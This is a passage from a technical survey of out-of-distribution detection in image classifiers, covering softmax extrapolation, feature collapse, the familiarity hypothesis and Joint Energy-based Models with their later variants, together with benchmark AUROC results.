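Rashid and colleagues prove that with the extra class, the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1 along any ray. This guarantee is weak on its own, because the probability could still tend to 0.999. For ReLU networks, they prove under a condition like Hein and colleagues' that the extra class has the highest probability in the limit for almost any direction. Neither result gives the distance at which the limiting behaviour begins.

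In tests of PreLoad, the far-away inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000. FPR95 on these was at least 99.4% with ordinary training and 0% with PreLoad, for all five training datasets. On more realistic OOD images, PreLoad lowered FPR95 from 51.1% to 6.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 25.9% for CIFAR-100. A plain extra class with an ordinary linear logit did about as well on these images, at 5.7% and 27.5%, so the squared features don't explain the improvement. Both methods also trained on 300,000 auxiliary images labelled as OOD, which ordinary training doesn't use. The squared features did help on the far-away inputs, where the plain extra class had an average FPR95 of 20% for both datasets, with large variation between training runs.

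Some networks avoid the problem without an added remedy. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, keeps the logits bounded if it comes late enough in the network. Confidence then can't get arbitrarily close to 1, though it can still be high.

### Features that lose the evidence

A network may extrapolate in the wrong direction from what is unusual about an input, or it may not respond to it at all. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the label depends only on x₁. In photographs of cats and dogs, x₁ might be the shape of the animal and x₂ the colour of the wall behind it. Then p(y|x₁,x₂) = p(y|x₁), so a network whose features contain only x₁ can reach the lowest possible cross-entropy loss. A network could also keep x₂ in its features, but this wouldn't lower the minimum loss, and weight decay shrinks any weights that carry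 x₂ without helping to reduce the loss.

Suppose all the training photographs had white walls and a test photograph has a bright green one. If the features h don't depend on the wall's colour, neither does any score s(h) computed from them, whether s is MSP, the energy score or a density fitted to the features. If the green-wall photographs also show the same mix of animals as the white-wall ones, every such score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for distinguishing the two groups. A score that uses an earlier layer might detect the colour.

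A trained classifier can map out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to the same regions of feature space as familiar ones, a problem researchers call feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the problem and credits the idea to van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020). *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) adds that OOD inputs are impossible to detect, in principle, where the two overlap. A closely related problem is "excessive invariance", a term associated with Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in which a classifier's output stays the same despite changes in the input that should affect it.

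*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse to neural collapse, in which the features of all the training inputs in a class shrink towards a single point. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can therefore discard nearly everything that distinguishes one cat from another. But neural collapse describes only the training inputs, so we cannot infer from it whether a fox's features would be at the cat point, at the dog point or somewhere between them.

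Test accuracy does not show whether a classifier's uncertainty estimates are reliable. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks trained on "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. Both networks reached about 99% accuracy, but one had strongly correlated features for the two classes, which can make its uncertainty estimates unreliable.

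Training a network to reconstruct its input from its features pushes it to keep more information, but some can still be lost. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that some features that did not help to separate the classes collapsed completely even with a reconstruction term in the loss. Residual connections did most to prevent this. Keeping the information also made classification worse in one experiment, where a network trained on MNIST digits performed worse on coloured digits when it was made to encode colour. The same conflict arises when a network has to flag a photo of a cat in fog as unusual and still label it a cat.

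The usual theoretical remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires the distance between two inputs' features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

K_L d(x,x′) ≤ d(h(x),h(x′)) ≤ K_U d(x,x′), with K_L > 0.

The lower bound rules out collapse because different inputs must have different features. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L < 1, the output distance is at least (1 − L) times the input distance, so the block satisfies the constraint. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most researchers who use this argument let L exceed 1 because that works better in practice, which removes the guarantee. It offers a weaker explanation, proving that under fairly mild conditions residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs. Such a network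 could still miss a difference in fine texture.

### Which failure matters more?

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, estimated how much extrapolation and overlap each lower AUROC on ordinary benchmarks. They trained a ResNet18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. They compared two scores for detecting those inputs: the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, and a density fitted to the final-layer features. They attributed the density's gain in AUROC over entropy to extrapolation, because an input that only the density detects must have features that lie away from the training features but in a region of high confidence. They attributed whatever the density still missed to overlap.

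| Trained on | AUROC of entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap causes more error than extrapolation, contrary to what the familiar pictures of runaway confidence suggest. However, extrapolation causes more error on the two simple greyscale datasets, while overlap causes more on the three colour ones. The division between overlap and extrapolation error is approximate, because the extrapolation column includes cases where training images were ambiguous and deserved low confidence, and a poorly fitted density would inflate the overlap column. Pearce and colleagues tuned the density at length to limit that second risk.

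### Why softmax scores often work

An average AUROC of 88.4% is far above guessing, for a score that the loss never asked to detect anything. Pearce and colleagues explain it by the geometry of the final layer. If the biases are small, the logit of class k is

f_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k,

where θ_k is the angle between the features and the weights of class k. In the networks they examined, the weight vectors had similar lengths and pointed in roughly evenly spread directions, and each class's training features lay close to the direction of its own weights. With three classes and weights of length 1, the effect on MSP is easy to compute.

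| Features | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Length 6, along the weights of class 1 | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 |
| Length 2, same direction | 2, −1, −1 | 0.91 |
| Length 6, halfway between classes 1 and 2 | 3, 3, −6 | 0.50 |

A trained network responds to the patterns that distinguish its classes, and an unrelated image usually contains few of them or combines them in odd ways. The network's confidence is high only when these features are strong and in a familiar combination. Pearce and colleagues found that out-of-distribution inputs tended to have shorter feature vectors that pointed further from any class's weights.

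One experiment tested whether the geometry of the final-layer weights matters. These weights were frozen in various arrangements in a small network, and the remaining layers were trained on three MNIST digits. All the arrangements reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only evenly spread weights and weights left free to train gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from images of clothing. Another experiment shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels and fed a network about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained digit-like features.

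This also explains why examples with one or two input values can mislead. For the two normal classes on a line, the simplest way to make an outlier is to scale up a familiar input, which strengthens every feature the network uses. These inputs have no complex patterns that an outlier could lack. An unfamiliar photograph is rarely a training photograph with its pixel values multiplied, and pixel values are bounded. Pearce and colleagues limit their claim to OOD images from unrelated datasets and to tasks whose classes overlap little. They don't address adversarial images, and they warn that softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds of OOD data.

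In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that scores such as MaxLogit succeed mainly because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, detection can work even in a network that has lost much information. Such a network cannot represent what is new about an unfamiliar animal, but it can still register that the usual signs of a cat or dog are missing.

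They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and held out the other four. On average, images from the known classes activated about ten features above a set level, and images from the held-out classes activated about six. For a more direct test, they trained a classifier on eight object classes and blurred the objects in its images to find which features responded to the object and which to the background. They then examined 857 images from seven held-out classes. In the image with the lowest MaxLogit, features that normally signal the presence of a known object accounted for 6.2 of the total logit shortfall of 7.5. Across all 857 images, such features accounted for almost all the variation in the score. This evidence fits the hypothesis well, but the detector performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.67.

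The hypothesis also led to three predictions, and the experiments bore out each of them.

- MaxLogit should beat the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average and does not select the features that matter for each class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.
- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
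- Learning more features should help. A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes had an AUROC of 0.757, which rose to 0.886 when it also learned 80 other classes, none of them among the OOD classes.

The Mahalanobis comparison is the least decisive, because that score would also do badly if its Gaussian model described the features poorly. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a detector of this kind misses, for example, an unknown animal photographed beside a dog, because the dog activates all the familiar features.

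### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

If detection depends on recognising familiar patterns, a classifier that recognises them better should also be a better detector. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-Set Recognition*, using classes they left out of training. Over a set of small benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for telling known classes from unknown ones. Across different architectures trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

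Longer training, more varied image augmentation and label smoothing (which softens the target labels) raised the AUROC of plain MSP from 67.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.7% to 82.7% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Switching to MaxLogit raised these figures to 93.6% and 83.0%. On average, MaxLogit performed about as well as the best specialised method when both used the improved training. Many earlier gains over MSP therefore came at least partly from training the networks more carefully than the MSP baseline.

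The correlation of 0.95 overstates how tightly accuracy and AUROC are linked, since it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard on both counts. Pearce and colleagues' frozen layers had equal accuracy but very different AUROCs, which shows that accuracy does not strictly determine AUROC.

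Vaze and colleagues suggest that calibration explains the link. A classifier is calibrated if, among predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and they expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated. But calibration on the training distribution constrains confidence only on inputs that distribution produces. For example, the exact posterior for two normally distributed classes is perfectly calibrated, yet it is most confident in the far tails. The familiarity hypothesis seems a better explanation, because it would explain why a network that has learned its classes well responds weakly to inputs from other classes.

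### Near-OOD inputs and the effect of pretraining

Unfamiliar inputs that share many features with a known class remain difficult. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to mistake, with high confidence, a new category for a training category that it closely resembles. Dietterich and Guyer's results for a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet indicate the size of the effect. The OOD inputs come from 1,000 other ImageNet categories, which Vaze and colleagues chose to be either less or more similar to the training classes.

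| Score | AUROC, less similar classes | AUROC, more similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| MaxLogit | 0.818 | 0.732 |

MaxLogit's advantage over MSP shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.4 as the classes become more similar. In Burapacheep and Li's experiments, the energy score's advantage over MSP disappeared on near-OOD inputs. The successors to MSP thus seem to improve on it most when the problem is easier.

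In Shijo and colleagues' 2025 comparison, error rates at a practical threshold were still high, and they depended more on the network than on which simple score was used. With MSP, each of the three transformers had a lower FPR95 than any of the three convolutional networks, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.

Pretraining on a large dataset seems to help a lot, at least with far-OOD inputs. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network separately on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants, each time using the other four as OOD inputs. The average AUROC was 99.0% for MSP and 100.0% for a density fitted to the features. The overlap between in-distribution and OOD features had almost disappeared. But satellite images look nothing like pets, so this was an easy test, and it doesn't show that pretraining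 would separate two similar breeds of dog.

Pretraining can also expose a network to classes that are later treated as OOD. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a vision transformer detected unknown classes better than its accuracy predicted, but its pretraining data had included those classes. To avoid this in tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they pretrained on photographs of places. MaxLogit then had an AUROC of 88.3% on the bird species least like the training species and 79.3% on the more similar ones. Prior exposure to the unknown classes is useful in deployment if it improves detection, but in a benchmark it means the AUROC no longer measures how the network treats inputs it has never encountered.

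## Can a classifier network be trained as a model of the joint distribution?

Cross-entropy does not constrain the overall level of the logits, so a network could use that level to store the log density of its input. Grathwohl and colleagues train an ordinary image classifier to do this and call the result a Joint Energy-based Model (JEM). The extra training is slow and unstable because it needs images that the network generates. JEM's density detects unfamiliar images better than some earlier density models, but usually worse than the softmax confidence of a plain classifier. Some later versions do considerably better.

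### Three distributions from one set of logits

JEM defines the joint distribution by exponentiating each logit and dividing by a constant:

p(x,y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of the exponentials over all labels, integrated over all possible inputs. Summing p(x,y) over the labels gives the input density:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax for p(y|x). The log density of x is the energy score minus log Z, and log Z is the same for every input.

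In a two-class classifier, adding 2 to both logits for a photograph leaves its class posterior unchanged but makes it exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable an input under JEM. Training with cross-entropy alone doesn't constrain that ratio, so JEM adds a loss term to constrain it.

### Why the density term needs generated images

JEM maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x) over the training data. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy training. For the second, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, where E is the energy, and both parts depend on the network's weights θ. The derivative of log Z is minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over the model's own distribution, so

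∂ log p(x)/∂θ = average over x′ from the model of ∂E(x′)/∂θ − ∂E(x)/∂θ.

Following this gradient lowers the energy of real inputs and raises the energy of inputs to which the model assigns high probability. The table of cats and dogs shows where this process ends. Suppose a model starts with the same energy for all three kinds of photograph, and so gives each a probability of one third. The gradient for each kind's energy score is then its frequency in the data minus its probability under the model.

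| Kind of input | Frequency in the data | Probability under the model | Gradient for the energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 0.40 | 0.33 | +0.07 |
| Garden | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| Beach | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |

Training raises the scores of indoor and garden photographs and lowers the score of beach photographs until the two columns of probabilities match. Cross-entropy does not push the mean logit up or down, but the log-sum-exp term does, because its derivatives with respect to the logits are the softmax probabilities, which sum to 1.

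With three kinds of input, anyone can compute the model's probabilities. With images, the average over the model's distribution covers every possible image, so JEM estimates it from samples. It draws them by Langevin dynamics, which starts from some image and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy while adding random noise:

x_{t+1} = x_t − (α/2) ∂E(x_t)/∂x + noise with variance α.

Z does not appear in the update, because it does not depend on x. If the step size α shrinks on a suitable schedule, the distribution of the images approaches the model's distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity.

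JEM does not meet these conditions. Grathwohl and colleagues set α to 2, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, but they use 0.01 and stop after 20 steps. They acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler. The procedure is closer to a short run of gradient ascent on the log-density, so the trained log-sum-exp is at best an approximation to a maximum-likelihood density.

### The training loop

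Each round of training has five steps.

1. Compute the cross-entropy loss on a batch of labelled images.
2. Choose starting images from a buffer of 10,000 images generated in earlier rounds. With a probability of 5%, start from uniform random noise instead.
3. Apply 20 Langevin steps to the starting images.
4. Add to the loss the energy of the real images minus the energy of the generated ones.
5. Update the weights and put the generated images into the buffer.

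Researchers call this kind of contrast between real and generated inputs contrastive divergence. (Grathwohl and colleagues' printed pseudocode gives the difference in step 4 the opposite sign. Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, print the sign that agrees with the gradient.)

The buffer saves time because the generated images keep improving from one round to the next. When every round started from fresh noise, stable training needed at least 80 Langevin steps per round, and each step takes about as much computation as a round of ordinary training. Even with the buffer, training a JEM took about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

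The loop resembles Hein and colleagues' training on noise images, but JEM lowers the energy score instead of the confidence, and its search goes much further from the starting noise.

### Why the factorisation matters

The joint likelihood also factors as p(x|y) p(y), and earlier energy-based models used that form. Here p(x|y) is exp(f_y(x))/Z_y, with a separate unknown constant Z_y for each class. If a network adds 5 to the "cat" logit of every image, Z_cat grows by a factor of exp(5), so p(x|cat) and the loss stay the same. But an image with logits of 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog" now has logits of 6 and 3, so its predicted label changes from "dog" to "cat".

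With this loss, the network therefore learns which images are typical of each class, but the levels of the classes relative to one another are not fixed. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM this way, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. They give the same explanation for the 49.1% accuracy of IGEBM, an earlier energy-based model. Factoring through p(y|x) also helps because cross-entropy has an exact gradient, so errors from the short Langevin runs affect only the log p(x) term.

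### What JEM costs in accuracy

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard Wide-ResNet. Much of this gap comes from removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of the whole batch. Grathwohl and colleagues removed it because they wanted each output to depend only on its own input. A Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation reaches about 93.6%, so the density term accounts for about 0.7 points of the gap.

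The drop in accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, where JEM's accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 74.2% for the same architecture without the density term. On SVHN, JEM's accuracy was 96.7%, about the same as the 96.6% of a plain network without batch normalisation. Glow, a normalising flow that can also classify, reached only 67.6% on CIFAR-10.

### Does JEM detect unfamiliar images better?

The next table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD inputs are house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-100 images, photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA) and interpolations between CIFAR-10 images.

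| Model and score | SVHN | Interpolations | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| IGEBM, density | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient norm | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, MSP | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Plain classifier, MSP | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Glow gives most SVHN house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. JEM largely avoids this failure, which is an improvement for a density model. But the plain classifier's MSP beats JEM's density on three of the four datasets, including by 26 points on SVHN, and does worse only on CelebA.

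Grathwohl and colleagues conclude that joint training improves OOD detection. Their results support this in comparison with Glow, and mostly in comparison with IGEBM. The evidence that it improves on a plain classifier is JEM's MSP, which has an average AUROC of 0.83 over the four datasets, compared with 0.79 for the plain classifier. That advantage comes entirely from CelebA, and JEM's average over the other three datasets is slightly lower. On uniform noise, JEM's density separates the images perfectly, but its MSP has an AUROC of only 0.41, compared with 0.97 for the plain classifier's MSP. On images with every pixel set to zero, JEM's density is at chance, at 0.51, while the plain classifier's MSP reaches 0.99.

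JEM compares even less favourably with the plain energy score. For the energy score of an ordinary Wide-ResNet, Yang and colleagues list AUROCs from Liu and colleagues' work of 0.91 on SVHN, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CelebA. JEM computes its density from the same log-sum-exp and does worse on all three. A NeurIPS reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper had asked about this gap. The networks and training procedures differ, so this is not a controlled test, but the gap still counts against reading the energy score as a density.

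JEM's density also differs between classes. The 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars. Within a class, the highest-density images had a centred object on a white background. A threshold on such a density accepts inputs partly because they resemble a high-density class or have a plain background, whether or not they are familiar.

### The gradient-norm score

Grathwohl and colleagues also propose a score that uses how fast the density changes around an input:

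s(x) = −‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖.

In high dimensions, a point can have high density even though samples almost never land near it, because the high-density region is tiny. The JEM paper predicts that the density around such a point changes quickly, so the gradient should be large and the score low. In the paper's table, this score beats JEM's density on all four datasets, and its average of 0.81 is slightly above the plain classifier's 0.79.

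The reasoning doesn't apply to every distribution. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, the length of the gradient equals the distance from the centre. The score is therefore highest at the centre and ranks inputs in the same order as the density does. With Glow, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.95 on SVHN but 0.29 on CelebA. The score's success with JEM is thus an experimental result about that model rather than a general property of densities.

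### Calibration and unlabelled images

Joint training seems to help more with calibration on familiar inputs. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report calibration errors of 5.5% for a softmax classifier and 4.2% for JEM. Grathwohl and colleagues found a larger improvement on CIFAR-100, where the plain network was badly overconfident and JEM was almost perfectly calibrated.

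A joint model can also learn from unlabelled images through log p(x). To test this, Grathwohl and colleagues kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Trained on those images alone, the plain network reached 78.0% accuracy and JEM reached 74.9%. Adding the remaining images without labels noticeably improved JEM's calibration but, to the researchers' surprise, not its accuracy. Bishop and Lasserre's experiment with points in a plane had suggested that unlabelled data could help place the class boundary.

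### Why training diverges

Training these models regularly failed. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the buffer occasionally supplied an image with much higher energy than even random noise. Its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the gradients of the other images in the batch and ruined the weights. Clipping the gradients or ignoring such images either failed to stop this or made the model worse. They mostly restarted training from a saved copy of the model with a different random seed, and late in training they doubled the number of Langevin steps to 40.

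With the buffer, the content of a generated image also came to depend on the length of its Langevin run, which would not happen with a proper sampler. Images that had been in the buffer for only a short time almost always looked like frogs, while old ones almost always looked like cars.

### Faster and more stable versions

In *JEM++*, Yang and Ji (2021) noticed that generated images contained extreme pixel values when training diverged, so they limited how far each step could move a pixel. They also replaced the random noise at the start with samples from normal distributions fitted to each class's training images. These samples have statistics closer to those of real images, so batch normalisation works again. To save time, they held the gradient through most of the network fixed for several steps and recomputed only the part through the first layer.

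With 10 full passes through the network per round, JEM++ reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and cut the time per epoch from JEM's 30.1 minutes to 20.1. With 20 passes, it reached 94.1% but took slightly longer than JEM. The starting images matter a lot. Without batch normalisation, accuracy was 91.1% when they were drawn from the fitted distributions and 88.6% when they were random noise, and the random-noise run diverged at epoch 28.

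VERA, a method from Grathwohl and colleagues, avoids Langevin steps by training a second network to generate the images. It is about 2.8 times as fast as JEM. Yang and Ji report that VERA's accuracy is 93.2% at one setting of its main weight and 76.1% at another.

Yang and colleagues built SADA-JEM by making two changes to JEM++. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which evaluates the gradient at nearby weights with a higher loss and so favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. They also stopped cropping and padding the real images in the density term, but not in the classification term. In tests with 10 Langevin steps, removing the cropping and padding made the generated images much more realistic but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.6%. Adding SAM then raised accuracy to 96.0%.

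The AUROCs below use each model's density, or the ordinary energy score for the plain classifier.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM++, 20 passes | 94.1% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| VERA | 93.2% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| SADA-JEM, 5 steps | 95.5% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SADA-JEM, 20 steps | 96.1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
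| Plain Wide-ResNet, energy score | – | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

SADA-JEM is the strongest evidence so far that a classifier network can gain from joint training. With 20 steps, its density beats the plain energy score on all three datasets, and it also beats the model's own MSP, which has AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.84. SADA-JEM's accuracy is almost equal to the 96.2% of an ordinary softmax classifier.

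But SAM also helps classifiers that have no density term. A softmax classifier trained with SAM reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10, 1.1 points more than SADA-JEM, which also uses SAM. On CIFAR-100, the softmax classifier reached 83.4% and SADA-JEM 77.3%. Yang and colleagues did not include the softmax classifier with SAM in their detection results. Since better training also raised the AUROC of plain classifiers in Vaze and colleagues' experiments, we cannot tell how much of SADA-JEM's improvement in detection comes from modelling the density.

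Yang and colleagues suggest that JEM and JEM++ detect out-of-distribution images poorly because cropping and padding spread the estimated density over too wide a range of images. The results partly fit this explanation. VERA, which also leaves out augmentation, has a higher AUROC than JEM on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but its AUROC of 0.33 on CelebA is worse than guessing. Improved contrastive divergence (ImCD), another energy-based method without augmentation in this term, has an AUROC of 0.91 on SVHN and 0.83 on CIFAR-100.

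SADA-JEM's default settings add no noise to the Langevin steps, which makes them plain gradient descent on the energy. Yang and Ji had already described such training as a game in which the sampler searches for low-energy images and the network raises their energy relative to that of real images. On this view, the generated images act as artificial OOD examples. That may be enough to produce a good detector, but it weakens the link between the score and the probability of an input.

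Image size still limits this kind of training. Yang and colleagues worked with 32 by 32 pixel images and report that 224 by 224 images need more Langevin steps, which already take more compute than any other part of training.

### Adversarial variants

Adversarial training also trains a network on images altered using gradients, so several researchers have combined it with energy-based models. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) trains a separate network for each CIFAR-10 class to distinguish its images from adversarially altered images of the other classes. Each network's output serves as an unnormalised log density for p(x|y). Yin handles the unknown constants Z_y by learning one offset per class, but this raised accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%. The networks' outputs were evidently already at comparable levels, unlike the logits of the JEM trained through p(x|y).

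A softmax classifier with ordinary adversarial training reached 90.83% accuracy on unaltered images, 2.7 points more than Yin's classifier. On adversarial images, Yin's classifier did better, with 72.27% against 70.17%. Yin names OOD detection as a reason to model p(x|y), but these figures measure resistance to attack rather than OOD detection.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) models real images, adversarial images and labels together. The paper reports that adversarial images usually lie in regions of low density and high energy, and it trains the network to reduce the energy difference between them and the originals. This could make adversarial images harder to detect. If an altered image of a cat has the same energy as the original, the network may label it correctly, but the energy score cannot flag the alteration.

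### Learning the density by removing noise

Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, replace Langevin sampling with a denoising task. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image to get a noisy image z. The best estimate of the clean image, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is

z + σ² ∂ log p(z)/∂z,

where p(z) is the density of noisy images. A one-dimensional example makes the formula plausible. If clean inputs follow N(0,1) and σ is 1, noisy inputs follow N(0,2). At z = 2 the slope of the log density is −1, so the best estimate of the clean value is 2 − 1 = 1. The noisy value moves towards the region where inputs are common.

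The network outputs a log density, and backpropagation gives its slope with respect to the image. The training loss adds the usual cross-entropy to a term that compares the clean image with an estimate of it computed from this slope. The constant Z doesn't depend on the image, so it doesn't affect the slope, and training doesn't require generating images.

Thiry and Guth use −(w·h)²/2 as the log density instead of the log-sum-exp, where h is the vector of features and w is a learned vector of weights. They compute the class posterior from separate logits. The level g(x), which is free in the logits, is set by its own small output layer, so the density and the classifier share features but not their final weights.

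On CIFAR-10 the joint network reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the same architecture trained only to classify and 96.5% for a standard ResNet18. It trained in 1.3 hours, while JEM took 36 hours on different hardware. The method also works on full-size ImageNet photographs, where it reached 68.6% accuracy after 208 hours of training, compared with 69.8% after 96 hours for a ResNet18.

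Stable training thus takes much less computation than before, but the evidence about OOD detection has advanced less. Thiry and Guth test classification, denoising and adversarial robustness, but mention OOD detection only as an expected use. Their network resisted adversarial attacks better than a plain classifier but less well than JEM. They admit that using stronger augmentation and less noise for classification than for denoising contradicts the assumption of a single joint distribution.

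### Is it the energy-based training that helps?

A joint model differs from a flow such as Glow in its training method, its architecture and its use of labels. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tried to separate the effects of these differences using small networks on images and on tables of sensor data. They trained energy-based models by contrastive divergence, by VERA and by sliced score matching, which fits the slopes of the log density. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve.

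Without labels, the three methods beat the energy score of a plain classifier by 36% to 63% on average, but the results varied widely between datasets. On one of the tabular datasets, the plain energy score reached 33% and contrastive divergence 98%, but with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the plain energy score was best. Compared with normalising flows, the average differences were only +12% for contrastive divergence, +4% for VERA and −4% for score matching, so energy-based training had no consistent advantage over another way of estimating density. Elflein (2021) reaches the same conclusion for most datasets in a longer thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*.

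Elflein and colleagues then added labels to the training, as JEM does, or added narrow layers that make a model trained without labels compress its features. The table shows the relative change in detection on natural OOD images.

| Training method | Labels, CIFAR-10 | Labels, Fashion-MNIST | Narrow layers, CIFAR-10 | Narrow layers, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | −10.8% | +47.2% | +20.2% | +68.0% |
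| Sliced score matching | +7.3% | +50.6% | +14.8% | +1.8% |
| VERA | −1.2% | +33.7% | +19.7% | +26.8% |

Labels helped a lot on images of clothing but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most claims about JEM. Narrow layers helped in every case. Elflein and colleagues infer that an energy-based model trained on raw images tends to learn low-level detail common to all natural images, and that labels or compression lead it to learn more about the image's content. Glow evidently needs more than labels, since a class-conditional version scored only 0.07 on SVHN in Grathwohl and colleagues' experiments.

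Training with labels reduced detection of unnatural inputs, such as noise and constant images, by about 12% on average. As Elflein and colleagues gave cross-entropy more weight, the model's density began to rise exponentially with distance from the data, which matches Hein and colleagues' result for ReLU networks. Adding a density term therefore does not by itself stop the logits from growing far from the data, because the generated images constrain the network only in the regions where they fall.

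*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) presents a version of JEM that does not diverge and classifies images and speech more accurately than a plain network. It attributes the gain in image accuracy to the training procedure, not the generative part. One variant amounts to a joint model defined only over the training points. Such a model may classify new images well, but its density is undefined for them, so it gives no principled basis for an OOD score.

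Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment on the objective itself in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained JEMs with the same architecture and data on 11 mixtures of the discriminative and generative terms, from purely discriminative to purely generative. To stop one term from dominating, they rescaled the generative term so that its gradient was similar in size to the other's. They then compared the networks with people on six kinds of visual task, including judging glossiness and recognising objects in distorted images. Intermediate mixtures, often near an equal split, matched people best on all six.

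Chang Ortega and colleagues tested whether the networks and people make the same errors on distorted images of known objects, not whether the networks could flag unfamiliar inputs. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that most other work on JEMs also concerns images. Elflein and colleagues' sensor data are an exception. On these data, labels improved the detection of left-out classes by 2% to 98% with all three training methods.

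## What does variational training change?

Variational methods replace an intractable probability with a bound that a network can optimise. Researchers apply them to the hidden variables of a model that generates inputs, to the features of a classifier, and to a network's weights. Only the model that generates inputs learns p(x). A classifier with variational features or weights still learns only p(y|x), although variational features supply a new OOD score. Diffusion models also train on a variational bound, and they can classify, but classifying with them takes a great deal of computation.

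### A lower bound on the likelihood

Energy-based training is difficult because of the unknown constant Z. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has no such constant, because it builds its density from distributions that already integrate to 1. To generate an image, it draws a short list of hidden numbers z, the code, from a standard normal distribution p(z). A network called the decoder then turns z into a distribution over images. With a separate decoder for each class y, the density of an image within its class is

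p(x|y) = ∫ p(x|z,y) p(z) dz.

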